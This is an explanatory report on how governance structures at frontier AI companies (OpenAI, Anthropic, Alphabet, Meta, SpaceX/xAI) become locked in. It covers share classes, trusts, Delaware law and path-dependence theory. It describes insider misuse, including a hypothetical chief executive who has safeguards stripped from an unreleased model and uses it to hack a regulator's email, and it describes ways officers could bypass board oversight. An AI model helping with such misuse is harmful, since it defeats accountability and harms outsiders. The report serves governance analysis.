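# Lock-in of Governance Structures at Frontier AI Companies

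## The parts of an AI company's governance and who holds them

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Each has a governance structure, the rules that determine who chooses its leaders, what those leaders may do without approval, and who can remove them. Some of these companies have added unusual parts to the standard structure, such as a nonprofit parent or a trust that elects directors, and several did so when they were young and had few shareholders. Some of these parts have since become hard to change, which is called lock-in. Governance structures also determine who, if anyone, could stop a company's leaders from misusing its AI.

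### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, but they have no right to give the chief executive orders. The directors, acting together as the board, have legal authority over the business. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest transactions and owe the company duties of care and loyalty. The officers, who are the chief executive and the other senior executives, run the company from day to day under powers that the board delegates. In an AI company, the officers ordinarily decide when a training run starts, which staff can use the resulting model and when it goes on sale. The board learns of most of these decisions from the officers themselves.

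The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that the board normally keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even where a founder has most of the votes. The founder is protected only indirectly, because he or she might soon vote out a board that tried. At SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, by contrast, only a vote of the Class B shares, which Elon Musk controls, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Fortune (2026).

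One person often fills several of these roles. Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. An officer who is also a director sits on the board that supervises the officers. Stock exchanges usually limit this overlap by requiring that most directors be independent of management, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies.

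### The certificate, the bylaws and private agreements

A company's governance rules are spread across several documents, which differ in who can read them and who can change them. Filing the certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, with a state creates the company. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Anyone can get a copy from the state, and most changes need a shareholder vote. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, calls the equivalent document a certificate of formation.

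Bylaws set out procedures, such as how the board calls a meeting, how many directors must attend, and what the committees do. A privately held company can keep its bylaws private, but a listed company has to publish them. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the board if the certificate allows it.

Private agreements are contracts among the company, its investors and its founders. One might promise an investor a board seat or a veto over the sale of the business. They bind only the parties, who can change them by consent, and outsiders may never learn the terms. An unlisted company's certificate can therefore leave out much of how it is governed. Some agreements become public. The California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state, published a memorandum of agreement with OpenAI. The memorandum lists amending Article III, which states the mission of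 OpenAI's for-profit company, alongside other major acts, such as a sale of material assets.

The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is not a certificate of incorporation. It is a statement of principles that OpenAI issued in 2018.

Much more becomes public when a company lists on a stock exchange, because it must first file a registration statement describing its finances and governance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the main share classes on its cover page. OpenAI is not yet listed, but it is considering listing as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Public information about its structure comes mainly from its own summaries and from material that state officials have released.

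### Devices against investor pressure

Most of the unusual parts of an AI company's governance are meant to keep investors from overriding its mission. Training frontier models costs more than donations or early revenue can cover, so developers sell shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Ordinary shareholders elect the directors, who can then replace a chief executive who holds back a profitable model because it seems dangerous. Founders who want the company to keep to its mission can try to change what directors must consider, who elects them, or how many votes each share carries.

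A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form addresses the fear that directors would breach their duty to shareholders if they gave up profit for a mission. It allows directors to make that choice but does much less to compel them, since they do the balancing themselves and, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the result. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is hard to accept, because OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC, and the foundation's power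 to appoint directors is a stronger form of control than a duty to weigh interests.

A **nonprofit parent** is a nonprofit organisation that controls a for-profit company. It has no shareholders and cannot distribute its surplus to private owners, so investors cannot buy control of it. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the standard example. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise capital. Investors could buy a claim on the profits but not the power to choose the board. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, had 26% of the equity in the for-profit, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft had roughly 27%. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. The weakness of this structure is that a nonprofit's directors commonly choose their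 own successors, so the mission rests on the judgement of a small group whom no outside voter can replace.

**Purpose trust.** An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trustees of a purpose trust pursue a purpose instead, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The leading example among AI companies is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect directors. Under the original plan, the number of seats it filled on a five-member board would rise in stages from one to three. The trust addresses a weakness of the PBC form, which is that investors who elect every director can pick ones who give the public benefit little weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements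 meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company, so that the people who choose most of the board don't gain from a higher share price.

**Multi-class stock.** A company can divide its shares into classes with different votes, often so that founders keep control with a small economic stake. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so Class B makes up 13.5% of the shares but has 60.9% of the votes. The class letters have no standard meaning across companies. The ten-vote stock is Class B at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, while Anthropic has no Class B and its classes are A, E, F, N and T.

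Multi-class stock is common well beyond AI. Of all companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. These figures come from the finance professor Jay Ritter and appear in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The usual defence is that founders need protection from impatient public investors, but this protects a company's mission only as long as the founders hold to it.

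### Insiders and insider misuse

Each of these devices limits what investors can do. Insiders, the people whose position gives them command of a company's AI or direct access to it, are a separate danger. These are the chief executive, the founders, senior researchers, and staff who can reach the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company's usage rules, monitoring or safeguards. Insiders' power varies a good deal, since an engineer acting alone has to work in secret, while a chief executive can give an instruction and dismiss those who object.

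Insider misuse is the use of a company's AI by its own leaders or staff to gain power or advantage they are not entitled to. Suppose a government agency is investigating an AI company. The chief executive has two engineers strip the safeguards from an unreleased model, then uses it to break into the agency's email and read what the investigators have found. No customer ever sees the model, and the shareholders might even profit. The term does not cover outsiders who steal the weights or customers who use the product for fraud. It also does not cover a careless, harmful product launch, unless someone inside is using the AI to gain an unfair advantage.

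To stop the chief executive in this example, someone has to find out what is happening and have the power to act. Company law gives that power mainly to the board, so whether anyone can stop the chief executive depends a good deal on who chooses the board's members.

### Who elects the board

The table is current as of 5 December 2026 and gives the date of the latest company record or announcement used for each row. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies, so their rows describe their parent companies' boards.

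| Developer | Board in question | Who elects it | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit parent, appoints every director | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | The LTBT elects a majority; the co-founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the votes for the rest | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Class A and Class B shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 52% of the votes | June 2026 |
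| Meta | Meta Platforms | Class A and Class B shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | May 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Class B shareholders elect a majority and both classes elect the rest; Musk controls both votes | June 2026 |

OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors of OpenAI Group at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update* adds that only the nonprofit can hire those directors, but it is not the only party that can fire them. The two boards share most of their members, so Foundation directors deciding whether to replace OpenAI Group's directors would mostly be judging themselves. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both in July 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the other as a non-voting observer. According to the OpenAI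 Foundation, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has the same arrangement.

Anthropic's row comes from the registration statement the company filed before its shares began trading on 19 November. The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

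Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which tells shareholders what they will vote on, lists ten board nominees for the 5 June meeting, including Page and Brin. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so Page and Brin can decide every seat if they vote together. The estimate of their combined vote comes from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal against the share structure.

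PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts Zuckerberg's holding at more than 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest. The share counts from April 2026 give similar figures. All twelve directors stood for election at Meta's meeting in May, according to a company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the voting rules but leaves Musk's share of the vote blank. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives it as 85.1% before the listing, and the sale of new shares in June will have lowered it somewhat. That reduction does not affect who elects most of the board. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of large shareholders, objected that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors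 for as long as a single Class B share existed.

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders who are insiders can choose the board that would have to stop them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body without ordinary shareholders fills all or most of the board seats. Meta, then called Facebook, already had two classes of stock when it listed in 2012. OpenAI has had a nonprofit at the top since 2015, though it rebuilt its structure in 2025. Anthropic's founders arranged to receive their controlling share immediately before the 2026 listing. How much can anyone do later if a company's founders and first investors fix these parts early?

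## What lock-in means for a governance structure

A governance structure is locked in when someone has a real stake in changing it but cannot get it changed, either because those who could change it gain from keeping it or because the change requires consents that nobody can gather. Age alone is poor evidence of lock-in. A company may keep a seven-member board for twenty years only because nobody has had a reason to add an eighth seat. That board is stable but not locked in, because the directors could add a seat at their next meeting. A structure is also not locked in if everyone who has to live with it, including people without a vote, would choose it again.

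Entrenchment is the deliberate use of rules to make a structure or an office-holder hard to remove. It can fail to produce lock-in, as when a founder writes an 80% voting requirement into the certificate of incorporation and a single buyer later acquires 85% of the votes. Lock-in can also arise without entrenchment. Over several funding rounds, a lender, two investors and a business partner might each, for their own reasons, get a contractual right to block a reorganisation, and nobody can then persuade all four to allow one.

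Lock-in also depends on who wants the change. SpaceX's other shareholders cannot alter the rule that protects Elon Musk from dismissal, but the rule hardly binds Musk himself. Some lock-in is desirable, because a mission trust would be of little use if investors could abolish it whenever it cost them money.

### How early choices come to bind

Path dependence means that a present arrangement depends on earlier choices, even when the reasons for them have gone. Much of the theory comes from the economics of technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Suppose half of all newcomers value technology A at 3 more than B, the other half value B at 3 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Newcomers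 arrive in random order and at first choose their favourite. If A gains a lead of more than three adopters by chance, however, even people who prefer B do better with A, and everyone picks A from then on, even though B might have been better in the long run. Under diminishing returns, where each adoption makes a technology less attractive, no lead becomes permanent.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the idea to political institutions. He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. His example is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one half to two thirds. By the thousandth draw, an extra ball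 hardly changes the mix. The final proportion of red balls can be almost anything, and the early draws largely determine it.

Following Arthur, Pierson attributes increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's wish to back the option they expect to win. A company with a nonprofit parent has something like each of these. Lawyers charge a good deal to set the structure up, directors learn to work within it, investors write contracts that assume it, and some staff join because they expect it to last. All this makes the structure harder to change, though a determined owner could still change it. Pierson also describes a mechanism that has more to do with power, in which people with authority can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more. For example, a founder who elects the board can ask it to propose a new share class that protects the founder's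 votes.

Pierson expected companies to be easier to remake than governments. A firm's owners have clear authority and usually share the aim of profit. Politicians know that their rivals may soon take office, so they build agencies that are hard to alter, sometimes so hard that the politicians themselves lose control of them. Founders of AI companies with a mission are in a similar position. They fear that later investors will take over and drop the mission, and they can use a nonprofit parent or a purpose trust to guard against this. Pierson's account of political institutions may therefore suit these companies better than his account of firms.

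The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote about founding conditions in a 1965 essay, republished as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010). He argued that founders can use only the forms of organisation available in their time, and that the basic structure then tends to stay. For example, European cities organised building work around specialised craft workers, subcontractors and craft unions before the industrial revolution, and this arrangement survived long afterwards. Later sociologists called the lasting mark of founding conditions imprinting. Stinchcombe explained that old forms persist partly because they still work and partly because tradition and vested interests preserve them. Only the second reason resembles lock-in.

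A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, measure "short" against how long the effects last, so a decade may qualify if its effects last a century. They insist on naming the institution for which a period is critical, because an upheaval that changes one institution can leave another untouched. That institution may be a single corporation. They also count periods in which people seriously considered a change and rejected it. A company that debates abolishing its trust before a stock market listing, and narrowly keeps it, has been through a critical juncture even though its documents stay the same.

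Capoccia and Kelemen disagree with Arthur about whose choices matter. Arthur imagined drivers on an island who settle by accident on one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe, the authorities in Paris imposed a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it to much of the continent. AI companies are closer to the European case, since a handful of founders, early investors and lawyers choose the structure deliberately. OpenAI made some of these choices as late as 2025, and Anthropic in 2026, years after they were founded.

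### Why a controller blocks a worthwhile reform

*A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (Bebchuk and Roe, 1999) gives the fullest answer to why people who would gain from a change don't simply pay those who would lose to accept it. Bebchuk and Roe wanted to know why rich economies that had grown alike in many respects still had companies with such different ownership. Most large American firms had dispersed shareholders, while 85% of the largest German firms had a shareholder with at least a quarter of the voting stock. They call it structure-driven path dependence when earlier ownership structures directly shape later ones, and rule-driven when earlier structures shape later ones through their effect on the law.

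Some structure-driven persistence is efficient. A company with dispersed owners will have spent money on pay schemes and independent directors that suit dispersed ownership, and the accountants and takeover specialists around it will have learned skills that suit it too. Switching to another structure may then cost more than the company would gain, especially if the two structures are about equally good.

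Other structures last because of private benefits of control. The people in charge get these benefits from their position and do not share them with the other owners. Examples include prestige and money diverted from the company. At an AI company, they might also include the power to decide what the company builds and who may use it.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 80 in total. One person owns ten of them, controls the company through extra votes, and gets private benefits worth 20. A reform would add 30 to the value of the shares and end the private benefits, so everyone together would gain 10. But the controller would gain only 3, a tenth of the 30, and lose 20. That would leave the controller 17 worse off, so the controller blocks the reform. Bebchuk and Roe's example uses the same company and reform, but their controller owns half the shares and would lose only 5.

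In general, let *k* be the fraction of the shares that the controller owns, *B* the private benefits and *G* the rise in share value. The owners as a group gain whenever *G* is greater than *B*. Without a payment, the controller agrees only if *kG* is greater than *B*, which means that *G* must exceed *B*/*k*. Any reform with *G* between *B* and *B*/*k* would make the owners richer as a group, and the controller will block it. With private benefits of 20, the range depends heavily on the controller's stake:

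| Controller's stake | Controller's part of the 30 | Net result for the controller | Rise in share value needed for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | −17 | More than 200 |
| 50% | 15 | −5 | More than 40 |
| 100% | 30 | +10 | More than 20 |

Multi-class stock makes the problem worse, because it lets a founder keep control while *k* shrinks. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 14% of the economic interest in Meta. By this arithmetic, he would gain financially from a reform that ended his private benefits of control only if it raised the total value of Meta's shares by more than seven times what those benefits are worth to him.

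Hired managers can block change for the same reason. In another of Bebchuk and Roe's examples, a takeover would add $10 to the company's value but end benefits worth $3 to its managers. Managers who own less than 30% of the shares would lose more from the deal than they gained, and they are often in a position to resist it.

### Why payments often fail

In the example with the 10% controller, the other owners would gain 27 from the reform. They could pay the controller 20, which more than covers the loss of 17, and still keep 7. Suppose these other owners are ninety people with one share each. Each would gain 0.30 from the reform and would have to contribute about 0.22. But each also gets the 0.30 without contributing if enough of the others pay, and one person's refusal hardly affects whether they do. Most will wait for someone else to pay, so the group never raises the 20.

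The controller could instead buy out the other owners, make the reform and sell all the shares at the new price. Shares worth 0.80 each now would be worth 1.10 afterwards, so the full set would sell for 110. The controller's current stake and private benefits are worth 28, so the controller comes out ahead only by paying less than 82 for the other ninety shares, or about 0.91 each. An owner who expects the plan to succeed will hold out for 1.10. If they all hold out, the ninety shares cost 99 and the controller is left with 11.

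Both difficulties depend on a company having many small owners. A private AI company with a few large investors can negotiate with all of them together, which makes a bargain much more likely. Listing on a stock exchange spreads the shares among many people, so it may lock in a structure that the company could have renegotiated before.

Some people who can veto a change in governance cannot accept payment for agreeing to it. Bebchuk and Roe raise the possibility that the law forbids paying union leaders to give up their seats on German boards. Charity directors may not personally take money for giving up control of the charity, and Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Investors who want to end such an arrangement have to persuade these people instead of paying them, so the arrangement can be locked in even though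 nobody profits from it.

Bebchuk and Roe do not think that structures last however inefficient they are. A controller would agree to change the structure if the gain were large enough, or if a law eliminated the private benefits of control. Competition also puts some pressure on companies, but one with a somewhat inefficient structure can still sell good products, and it may only have to issue more shares to raise the same sum. The SpaceX and Anthropic listings show that investors will buy shares without control on a vast scale, although the sums raised do not show how much more they would have paid for shares with control.

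The calculation counts only what owners and controllers gain or lose. It leaves out harm to other people, which matters for AI companies. If a chief executive used an unreleased model to break into a regulator's email, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. A reform that prevented this might add nothing to the share price, and shareholders would then have no financial reason to pay for it. A reform might also raise the share price by removing a safeguard.

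### How ownership shapes the law

Rule-driven path dependence works more slowly. Laws suit existing companies because courts, accountants and managers have adapted to those laws, so even a public-spirited legislature may sensibly leave the laws unchanged. People who control companies also use corporate money and connections to lobby. American managers of companies with dispersed owners supported laws that make hostile takeovers difficult, which helped keep ownership dispersed. Where controlling shareholders dominate, they have an interest in laws that let them extract private benefits, and those benefits encourage them to keep control.

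This part of the theory is about countries, and it applies less easily to a single company than the example of the controller does. An American company can also move its incorporation to another state with little effect on its business, so no single state's law has to bind it permanently. But the people who control the company usually decide whether it moves, and they are unlikely to choose a state whose law weakens them. State law also sets the votes required for a change.

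### Gradual change behind a fixed form

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. As Pierson reports their argument, a past choice is meaningfully inefficient only if people could have made a better one with what they knew at the time. Where a better option does exist, investors can profit by backing it, so markets seldom leave it unused. Pierson replies that this works only if investors can capture the gains, and that nobody can patent a better institution. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is stronger for companies than for governments, since a buyer can acquire a badly governed firm, fix it and sell it at a profit. But the controller must agree to sell, and may refuse in order to keep the private benefits of control. The buyer also cannot capture the gains to outsiders who are spared harm by better governance.

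Another objection is that formal structure may matter less than it seems. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued that a company's governance can change in function while its form stays the same. Bebchuk and Roe cite some supporting evidence from the economist Steven Kaplan, who found that similar influences affected board turnover in Germany, Japan and the United States, despite the countries' very different ownership structures. But Bebchuk and Roe answer that a controlling shareholder still makes a substantial difference to how a company is run. Both views can be right, because boards of many kinds may dismiss managers who lose money, which all owners dislike, and still differ over a profitable project that the controller wants and others think dangerous.

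The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen observed that institutions often survive crises largely intact and change a great deal in quieter times. They questioned the view that institutions stay stable for long periods between short upheavals. Capoccia and Kelemen name layering, conversion and drift as alternatives to their own model of change. In layering, people add new rules on top of old ones. Anthropic's trust kept its right to elect most of the board when the founders received their controlling share, but that right may give it less power now that the founders have power too. In conversion, people turn an existing structure to a new purpose, as when founders who obtained extra votes to protect a mission use them to protect their own jobs.

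Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. For example, an AI company's certificate might require independent directors to approve any training run that costs more than $100 million. When the company adopts the rule, every frontier model costs more than that. Five years later, better methods let the staff train a far more powerful model for $40 million, so they no longer need the directors' approval. The directors propose a lower limit, but the amendment needs the votes of the founder, who prefers to train models without asking and refuses. The founder's veto locks in the rule's wording, and the rule's effect drifts because no one can update it.

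### A test for later cases

To judge whether a structure is locked in, we need to know who must consent to a particular change, what each of them would lose by it, and whether anyone can bypass the existing rule without changing it. Data on how long companies keep their structures cannot show whether a structure is locked in, because structures also last when everyone likes them.

A list of the consents needed to change a governance structure should count each person once, even if they hold several positions. If a founder is chairman, holds the largest stake and elects the directors, a change that needs the approval of the board, the chairman and the largest shareholder may need only that founder's approval. People whose consent is needed may stand to lose influence or reputation as well as money, and trustees with nothing to lose personally may still refuse because they think the change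 would betray their purpose.

Officers may bypass a governance structure by, for example, keeping a project just below the size that requires approval, moving staff and technology to a company with different rules, or filling a supervisory body with allies. Sometimes they can break a rule outright because nobody who knows about the breach has the right to sue.

In the training-run example, the directors cannot tighten the rule because a lower limit needs the consent of the founder, who would lose a valuable freedom. The officers can avoid the existing limit by spending $40 million, so they do not need to loosen it.

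## Legal rules that make a structure hard to change

In the training-run example, the founder who refuses a lower spending limit relies on a rule about who must consent to an amendment. For OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the largest American companies, that rule comes from Delaware corporation law. The law's default requirements for changing a company's structure are fairly low, but the people who write the certificate of incorporation can raise them considerably.

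### Amending the certificate

A certificate of incorporation is easiest to change before the company receives its first payment for stock. Until then, a majority of the directors can amend it without a shareholder vote under section 241, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. After that, section 242 requires the board to adopt a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. According to Open Casebook, a collection of law-teaching materials, shareholders cannot start this process themselves, so the directors can block an amendment by declining to propose it.

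The amendment needs a majority of all voting shares, so a share that isn't voted has the same effect as a vote against. If the holders of 30% of the shares don't vote, the amendment needs more than 71% of the votes cast.

An amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of one class of stock also needs a majority vote of that class, even if the class normally has no votes. A trust that holds a special share can therefore veto any amendment that takes away the share's right to elect directors. But the Delaware Supreme Court reads the rule narrowly. Holders of Fox Corporation's nonvoting Class A stock wanted a class vote on an amendment that protected officers from paying damages for carelessness, because they were losing a right to sue. The court held that this right was not a special right of Class A. By the same reasoning, a trust whose share only elects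 directors probably has no class vote on an amendment that deletes the company's public benefit, unless the certificate gives it one.

The certificate can also require a larger vote of shareholders or directors for any action, according to the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter. Under Section 242, changing such a supermajority clause takes the same vote that the clause itself requires. If a clause requires 80% of the votes to approve a merger, holders of 51% cannot repeal the clause and then approve the merger themselves. Anyone with slightly more than 20% can block both the merger and the repeal.

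### Electing and removing directors

Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, lets a company's certificate of incorporation give one class of stock the right to elect some of the directors, and give some directors more votes than others. Shareholders can usually remove a director without cause by majority vote, but if a particular class of stock elected the director, only that class can do so.

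Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down a proposed bylaw that would have reduced the size of the board. A hostile board majority therefore cannot remove a trust's directors, and neither can the chief executive.

A company can also divide its board into three groups and elect one group each year. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, and a new majority owner may need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

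### Shareholder agreements

A founder can get a veto by contract, without changing the certificate. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed an agreement in 2014 that required its founder's consent for many board decisions. A pension fund sued in 2023, and the Court of Chancery ruled in 2024 that parts of the agreement were invalid because they took too much power from the board. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the statute, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* recounts.

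Section 122(18) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The board decides what the company must receive in return, and other shareholders get no vote. A term cannot be enforced against the company if it contradicts the certificate of incorporation or would be unlawful if included there. Within those limits, a board friendly to the founder can quickly create a veto that later boards cannot remove without the founder's agreement.

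Such agreements become harder to challenge as they age. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the fund had sued too late, nine years after the signing. It did not decide whether the terms were valid. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the decision to make such challenges harder in practice. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that the decision depended on whether the terms were "void" or "voidable". A void term can be challenged at any time, while a challenge to a voidable one can come too late. A term is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing. Most founder vetoes could lawfully go into a certificate of incorporation, so an investor who discovers one in an agreement several years after it was signed may be too late to challenge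 it.

### What PBC status adds

The duty to balance leaves a PBC's directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. Under these provisions, directors owe no duty to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by a reckless model release cannot sue them for breaching the duty to balance.

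Shareholders who sue over how directors balance competing interests must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If a frontier developer is worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs need $10 billion of its stock while it is private, but only $2 million once it lists. Listing may disperse the owners and make a bargain over governance harder, but it also gives many more of them the right to sue. They would still have to prove a breach of a very forgiving standard.

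PBC status used to be harder to leave. The statute once required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments and mergers (AALS guide for clinical law teachers, 2021), but amendments in 2020 removed that requirement. A board can now propose deleting the public benefit, and an ordinary majority of the outstanding stock can approve the change. Founders who want the status to last must write their own supermajority clause or special class vote.

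The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Section 124 allows Delaware's attorney general to seek to dissolve any corporation or stop its unauthorised business, but this power falls well short of supervising how directors weigh profit against safety.

### Charitable assets

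A nonprofit charity must use its property for its charitable purpose. It can pay reasonable salaries and buy things at a fair price, but it cannot distribute its property to directors, donors or investors. If it closes, its remaining property must go to another charitable use. The people behind a charity therefore cannot agree to abandon its original aim and divide the proceeds, as shareholders in a business can.

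A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general do this on the public's behalf. They can demand records and ask a court to remove directors, recover misused property or stop a transaction. Donors and members of the public usually cannot sue, though a fellow director often can. The attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on their authority over nonprofits when they attached conditions to OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025.

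Courts can hold a charity to its specific purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit had leased out its Los Angeles hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on neighbourhood clinics. Clinics are charitable too, but a California appeals court held that the nonprofit had to use its assets to run a hospital. A charity that changes the wording of its purpose may still have to use the property it already holds for the original one.

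Under Delaware law, a nonprofit corporation cannot merge with a PBC, and a charitable one cannot convert into another kind of entity if it would lose its charitable status. Yet a charity's certificate can be easier to amend than a company's, because a majority of its governing body is enough unless the certificate requires more. The charity may also sell a business, or its control over one, for fair value and spend the money on its purpose. The attorney general then has to judge whether the price is fair and whether money can replace control, which is difficult when the purpose is the safe development of AI. Attorneys general also have limited staff, and many are elected officials with other priorities, so the protection depends on their willingness to enforce the rules.

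### Purpose trusts

English and American courts traditionally refused to uphold most trusts that had a purpose but no beneficiaries, because nobody could sue to enforce them. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the attorney general could enforce them. Delaware and many other states now allow noncharitable purpose trusts by statute. The trust document can name someone to enforce the purpose, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint someone.

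The choice of enforcer therefore matters about as much as the choice of trustees. A trust document might name the company itself, or shareholders above a certain stake, but neither is likely to sue trustees for being too lenient with a profitable company. An independent enforcer with a budget and a right to information would be a stronger check. The attorney general does not ordinarily supervise noncharitable trusts, so a noncharitable mission trust lacks the public enforcer that a nonprofit parent has.

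The trust document governs how the trustees should use their special share, but the company's certificate determines what powers that share carries. Even perfectly loyal trustees are of little use if the certificate lets other people cancel the share.

### A veto count

Suppose a Delaware AI company called Northfield has seven directors. A trust owns one special share that entitles it to elect four of them, and the common shareholders elect the other three. The founder, who is chief executive, has 40% of the common votes, a cloud-computing partner has 24%, three investment funds have 7% each, and employees have 15%. The special share's only other voting right is the class vote that the statute gives it.

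The certificate also lets holders of at least 85% of the common votes end the special share's right to elect directors without board approval. This override has to be a condition in the share's own terms, because an ordinary amendment would give the trust a class vote on its own loss of power, whatever the certificate provided. Delaware law lets a share's terms depend on an outside event, such as a decision by other people.

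| Change | Consents needed | Who can block it alone | Who can force it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Four directors | The trust's four directors, voting together | The same four directors |
| Remove one of the trust's directors without cause | The special share | The trust | The trust |
| End PBC status | Four directors and over 50% of common votes | The trust's directors | Those directors, with the founder and the cloud partner (64%) or with everyone except the founder (60%) |
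| Amend away the special share's powers | Four directors, over 50% of common votes and the special share | The trust | The trust, with either of those groups of shareholders |
| Use the override | 85% of common votes | The founder or the cloud partner | The founder, the cloud partner and all three funds (exactly 85%), or those two, the employees and one fund (86%) |

The table assumes that the trust's directors vote as the trustees wish. But these directors owe their duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees. The trustees can then replace them, but only if they learn of the disagreement in time.

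Employees cannot block the override even if they all refuse, because the other shareholders hold exactly the 85% of votes it requires. Two funds cannot block it either, but three can. The founder can block it alone, which is a serious weakness. If the founder wins over the trustees, perhaps by persuading them to appoint friends, the other shareholders cannot override the trust because they hold only 60% of the votes. The override therefore lets shareholders correct a trust that has become hostile to the founder, but not one that has become the founder's ally, which is the more dangerous case when the founder is the person misusing the AI.

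With a lower threshold of 60%, the other shareholders could act without the founder, but the founder and the cloud partner could also abolish the trust by themselves the first time it delayed a profitable model.

### Ways round the vetoes

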